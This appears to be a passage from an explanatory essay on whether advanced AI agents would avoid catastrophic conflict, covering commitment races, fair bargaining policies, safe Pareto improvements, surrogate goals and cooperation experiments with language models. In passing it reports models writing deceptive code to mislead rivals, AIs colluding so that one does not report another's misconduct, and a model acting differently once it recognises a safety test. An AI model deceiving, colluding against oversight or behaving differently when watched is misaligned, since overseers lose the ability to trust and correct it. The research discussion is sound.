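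Neural networks are even harder to inspect, because their commitments aren't written down as readable rules. So far, researchers can explain only part of what happens inside these models, even the ones they build themselves.

Those researchers have full access to their models and know how they trained them. An AGI inspecting a rival might have neither advantage, and the rival might have prepared for the inspection. But AGIs might be much better at this research than people are. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that independently trained agents may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate, which competing companies may not do.

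### Barriers early in a takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that sufficiently advanced AIs would eventually solve these problems. The dispute is then partly about what happens before then. Clifton and colleagues warn that strategic pressures early in a multipolar takeoff could make it risky to adopt the technologies that help agents cooperate.

Suppose two AGIs are improving quickly, and each could spend three months rebuilding itself into a form that the other can check. If only one does this, it falls three months behind. Both might prefer to pause their improvement and rebuild at the same time, but each would need to know that the other had paused. That would require a binding agreement, which they could not make until they had rebuilt themselves.

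AGIs may also become able to start a war before they can verify each other's promises. An AGI can develop a cyberweapon alone, but a system for verifying promises works only if its rival accepts it and can use it too. If both sides expected such a system soon, they would have a reason to put off fighting until it was ready. This would not help if one side was falling behind, because waiting would weaken that side's position.

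Partial progress toward transparency and commitment could make conflict more likely. Suppose A demands 0.2 from B and threatens a strike in which A would lose 0.1 and B would lose 0.3. If A can't commit itself, the threat isn't credible, because A would gain nothing by striking. If A can commit itself and prove it, B gives in and there is no strike. But suppose A commits itself and can't fully prove it, so B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is bluffing. B then expects to lose 0.15 on average by refusing, which is less than the 0.2 it would lose by giving in, so it refuses and A carries out the strike.

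A might still make the threat. It gains 0.2 if B pays and loses 0.1 if B refuses, so the threat is worth making if A thinks the chance that B will pay is more than one in three. Slightly improving A's ability to commit could therefore lead to a conflict that would not have happened if A could not commit at all, or if it could fully prove its commitments.

### Experiments with AI agents

Recent experiments have tested whether AI agents cooperate more when they can make binding deals. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, and told them to maximise their own points. The models averaged 7% on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

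In one version, the models could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each model did. Each model proposed a contract, the group voted for one, and the models then decided whether to accept it. This raised the average to 80%. Letting models hand their decision to a mediator, whose full plan everyone could see in advance, raised it to about 70%. Showing models their partners' records with other models was much less effective, with averages between 23% and 32%.

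Without contracts or mediators, the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned over 85% on the same scale and GPT-4o earned 24%. The more capable models cooperated less when nothing bound them, but made better use of binding deals when they were available. This fits the optimists' view that capable agents will use good tools for cooperation. However, the researchers' software enforced every deal, so the experiment couldn't test whether AIs could create such tools themselves.

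Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained simpler learning agents under a similar arrangement. Each agent announced what it planned to do, saw the others' plans and chose whether to commit. If all of them committed, the environment made them follow their plans. Otherwise they acted freely. These agents cooperated more than agents trained by several standard methods. They didn't have to show each other their code, a requirement Zhu and colleagues think may be impractical, but they again relied on outside enforcement.

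In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed their opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that studies of this kind have found deceptive behaviour as well as cooperation, so being able to read each other's code doesn't stop agents from writing code meant to mislead.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs could learn about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received probabilities for which program it was facing, ranging from uninformative to certain. Greater transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation. It also increased cooperation in a simulated population where programs with higher scores became more common.

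This work was meant to find out when AIs might collude, for example when developers want one AI to report another's misconduct. Developers may therefore have a safety reason to limit the transparency that could help AIs avoid war with each other.

Full transparency did not guarantee cooperation either. When players could choose from eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria in which everyone cooperated and got a payoff of 2, one in which players cooperated some of the time and averaged 1.5, and others in which everyone defected and got 0. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that universal defection remains an equilibrium with contracts or mediators. An agent that expects its rival to defect no matter what gains nothing by offering to cooperate.

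DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem has the same difficulty, because it shows that an efficient equilibrium exists but not that agents will find it. The devices it uses punish any device that doesn't match. Two AGIs that both want peace and can read each other perfectly could still punish each other if they had committed to different settlements.

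## Would capable agents make compatible demands?

Two AGIs that both want peace may still disagree about its terms. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes collective action problems, where agents want the same outcome, from bargaining problems, where they want different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two AIs can each promise to cooperate if the other does. When they have to divide a prize, they must also choose which division to cooperate on. Greater capability should help agents reach an outcome they agree on, but DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that it will make them agree on one.

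Agents that can read each other's code can still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows this with an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, both owners get nothing. Each owner can submit a program that always insists on the owner's favourite slot, or a flexible one that gives way to a program that always insists. An owner who expects the other to submit the flexible program does best by submitting the insistent one. If both owners expect this, both programs insist and there is no meeting, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because the owners have already chosen them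 by then.

### Commitment races

Each side gains by insisting on its demand if the other gives way, so each has a reason to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

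Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Such agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing earlier. "Earlier" here means before learning what the other side has committed to, rather than earlier in clock time.

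In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and can't avoid all-out war.

The two standards can produce nearly the same division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 and get nothing if they fight. A's utility equals its share, and B's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A about 0.67 of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 0.62. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they fight even though their demands differ by only about 5%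 of the prize.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni explains why two AIs might not promise to drop their demands if those demands clash. Suppose each AI can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. An AI that promised to back down would encourage its rival to demand as much as it liked, so both might refuse to make the promise.

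Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argued that an AI could bind itself permanently by changing its code, which no person can do, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. Concern for reputation might also restrain AIs less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo did not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and was not certain that the problem is big.

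A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that an agent only has to commit before it looks at its rival's commitment, so it doesn't need to rush and can choose a moderate demand. The post also proposes commitments that limit the losses when demands are slightly incompatible. If two agents each demand 51% of a pie, each destroys a little of the other's share in proportion to the shortfall. Both end up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

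Days later the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent following this plan would do better to make an exception for any rival that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Yielding to such a rival avoids a fight, and it can't have encouraged the demand because the rival didn't know about the exception. But if agents make this exception, committing blindly to an extreme demand becomes worthwhile after all.

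### The case for fair demands

Yudkowsky answers that capable agents would not reward extreme demands. In comments that DiGiovanni cites, Yudkowsky recommends committing to a fair share and refusing unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy.

Suppose a fair share is 0.5 and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. If a rival demands 0.8, the agent accepts with probability 0.6. The rival then expects 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by asking for half. If the rival demands only 0.55, the agent can accept with probability 0.9, since the rival still expects slightly less than 0.5. A rival that asks for 0.55 because it honestly disagrees about what is fair therefore faces conflict only 10% of the time, and a greedy rival still expects less than it would get by asking for half.

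Yudkowsky also suggested a procedure for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists fallbacks that are worse for both sides, but especially for itself. In his example, an agent starts at 100 points each, then lists 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is very skewed, the two lists should meet somewhere in the middle. Neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, and the result is wasteful but better than a fight.

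DiGiovanni also attributes to Yudkowsky the broader argument that we should suspect bargaining has a solution because the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma turned out to have one. The distinction between cooperating and agreeing on terms weakens this argument. But the Fair Policy doesn't depend on the argument, and the policy works well against any rival that knows about it and responds sensibly.

### Why fairness may not be enough

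A rival that commits early may not know which policy it will face. Suppose it must demand either 0.5 or 0.8, and that a fraction *r* of the agents it might meet accept anything, while the rest follow the Fair Policy. Demanding 0.8 earns it:

0.8*r* + 0.48(1 − *r*)

This is more than 0.5 whenever *r* is above 1/16, so a few agents that always give in are enough to make the high demand worthwhile. If fair agents refuse more often, accepting the demand only 40% of the time, *r* has to be above 3/8, but then 60% of the high demands made to fair agents end in conflict. The calculation leaves out the chance of meeting another agent that demands 0.8, which would make the high demand less attractive.

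DiGiovanni argues that the Fair Policy therefore solves the problem only under one of two assumptions. One is that rivals choose their demands in response to the policy. But an agent following the policy won't adjust to its rival's demand, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the rival may refuse to adjust for the same reason.

The other assumption is that virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the Fair Policy. The most effective way to reason about bargaining depends on the other agents, so very capable agents may not converge on one method as we might expect them to in engineering. Two AGIs that had dealt with different rivals, or started with different beliefs about the rivals they might meet, could learn different methods. They may also have to bargain before they are capable enough to have converged.

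Some decision theorists hope that similar agents would cooperate because each could treat its own choice as settling the other's. An agent facing an exact copy of itself can infer that if it is fair, the copy will be too. DiGiovanni doubts that this reasoning would extend to separately built AGIs. Even if they accepted the same decision theory, they might model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

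Another proposal is for agents to be "updateless", meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their bargaining position. This could save an agent from a commitment it made too hastily. But two updateless agents would each ignore the other's demand, so they would be back in a game of Chicken.

An agent may not want to use Yudkowsky's list of fallbacks. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy that expects an aligned AI called Friendly to back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to use the list, Friendly no longer has to fear a costly war and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

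These objections challenge confident claims that conflict won't happen. DiGiovanni expects that "smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall", partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, which makes unfair demands riskier.

### Making clashes less costly

Even if agents can't be relied on to make compatible demands, they might still limit the damage when their demands clash. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two states might agree that if negotiations over a territory fail, they will hold a lottery instead of fighting, with each state's odds the same as in a war. They can make the same demands as before and don't have to agree on what is fair.

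The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. An agent with a surrogate goal deliberately comes to care about something it previously had no reason to care about, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about.

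Suppose B threatens A with a strike that would reduce A's utility by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. A builds a successor that hates being shot with a water gun as much as it hates the strike, and gives in to either threat equally often. If using the water gun reduces B's utility by only 0.09, B prefers to make that threat instead. B is as likely as before to get what it wants, but if the successor refuses and B fires the water gun, A's original interests are unharmed.

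Agents may disagree about which improvement to use. One state might accept only a lottery whose odds reflect its military strength, while the other insists on even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The disagreement could recreate the bargaining problem the improvement was meant to solve.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution using programs that first check what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. If the result is inefficient, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Otherwise, the original result stands.

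Under certain assumptions, agents are provably willing to use programs that guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the game where each side insists on 0.8 of the prize or accepts what is left, the efficient outcomes give the two sides 0.8 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 each. The lowest of these payoffs for either side is 0.2, so when both insist on 0.8, each now gets at least 0.2 instead of nothing. For example, a lottery with a 40% chance of an even split and a 60% chance of nothing would give each side 0.2 on average.

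A can safely offer this fallback because it gives B no more than B would have got by giving in completely. If it gave B more, B would have a reason to hold out for the fallback instead of accepting A's demand. A adds to its set the outcomes that give B exactly 0.2 and A at least 0.2, and B does the reverse. The two additions overlap where each side gets 0.2.

The guarantee is weaker if the sides can divide the prize however they like, since one efficient outcome then gives A nothing and another gives B nothing. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues describe two nations disputing a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each of them 50. Their method guarantees only that neither nation does worse than if it had given up the whole territory. That guarantee would still rule out mutual annihilation if both nations would rather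 yield to any demand than be destroyed.

The proof assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, commit independently and can read each other's programs exactly. Each must also believe that its rival won't punish it for offering a fallback, and must be willing to offer one whenever doing so doesn't lower its own payoff. The result doesn't require the agents to predict each other correctly, so it improves on theorems that assume they are already in equilibrium.

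### When a softer clash encourages harder demands

Guaranteeing 0.2 after a clash changes the reasons for insisting. Let *q* again be the probability that the other side insists. The average payoffs are now:

- for insisting: 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*
- for accepting: 0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*

With the fallback, insisting is better unless the other side is certain to insist, in which case the two options are equal. Without it, insisting was better only if *q* was below 0.6. Two agents that choose their demands with the fallback in mind may therefore both insist and get 0.2 each, less than the 0.32 each would expect if both insisted with probability 0.6 in the original game. The fallback helps both sides if their demands stay the same, but it can hurt them if it makes them demand more.

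Macé and colleagues answer that agents should bargain as they would without the fallback, and offer it only to rivals that do the same. They call the first condition participation independence, meaning that an agent's demand doesn't depend on whether its rival accepts the fallback. If A would demand 0.5 from a rival that refused the fallback, it must also demand 0.5 from one that accepted it.

This doesn't fully solve the problem. When both sides commit without seeing the other's choice, neither can make its demand depend on whether the other takes part, so both satisfy the condition automatically. But they can still demand more because they *expect* a fallback. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda gives the example of an agent that demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse.

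A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, would rule this out by requiring an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part. In the insisting game, each side would have to choose as if the payoff from a clash were still zero. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider this condition important, but that the precise argument for it is unclear. A rival would also need evidence of what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

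Surrogate goals might make that evidence unnecessary. If A's successor dislikes the substitute outcome as much as a war, it has no new reason to insist on its demands. A could then leave the bargaining to the successor, and B would only need to verify the successor's goals. But A may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, A could first set high demands, knowing that a clash won't hurt anything it cares about.

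The proof also has a gap. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the programs offer the fallback to any rival with a suitable program, even one that has become more aggressive. A rival therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive, so the assumption that it won't punish the offer in this way is doubtful. An *Update for readers* on Macé and colleagues' post accepts the criticism and suggests offering the fallback only to rivals that don't respond like this. It describes the repair as promising but expresses little confidence that it works.

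DiGiovanni's agenda leaves other questions open, including what happens when one agent commits first and the other sees that commitment. Unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds, but DiGiovanni wants to check this more carefully. DiGiovanni also warns that developers could accidentally prevent AIs from using these methods. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

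### Could we leave the problem to future AIs?

A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 post asked why people should work on these questions, which are technical problems in decision theory and bargaining. The commenter argued that advanced AIs should be good at solving such problems, would have strong reasons to solve them, and would know far more about the situations they faced.

DiGiovanni agrees that people can leave some of the work to AIs, but worries about what happens before those AIs are ready. Early AGIs might enter a commitment race without being better at this kind of reasoning than human specialists. People might also build bad commitments into them, such as by training one to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards. And some agreements depend on establishing credibility early, so a wiser successor might not be able to establish it in time.

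DiGiovanni also doubts that there is one correct decision theory that all AGIs would converge on. If there isn't one, a cleverer AI might take a gamble that is rational by its own standards but reckless by ours. Even an AI that tried to do what its overseers wanted might need an instruction to consult them before making unusual commitments.

The objection is strongest if AIs become very good at this research before any of them can make dangerous binding commitments. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is likely enough to rely on, given the stakes. DiGiovanni reports from informal experience that the models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with substantial background material. They could already help with some research tasks, and DiGiovanni thought the range of such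 tasks might soon grow quickly.

### What language models can tell us

Experiments with language models provide more evidence about willingness to cooperate than about agreement on terms. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, used the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, so their results don't show whether more capable models would agree more often on how to divide a prize.

The ultimatum game comes closer because it is about dividing money. Most models readily accept low offers, which avoids conflict in a single game but could encourage other agents to make high demands.

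DiGiovanni proposes tests aimed more directly at commitments. Researchers would look for cases where a model recommends an irreversible demand without considering safer alternatives, or rejects a safe Pareto improvement because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. They would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other AI agents. Later tests could use Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, and Project Kahn, which simulates nuclear crises. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well the results will apply to future AIs.

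Simulated crises have a further limitation. A model playing a national leader may escalate because leaders do so in the stories it learned from, or hold back because it recognises a safety test. The imaginary war also does no damage to any goals of its own. Such a game can show whether a model can identify incompatible demands, but not whether an AGI with its own goals would risk a real war to get the larger share.
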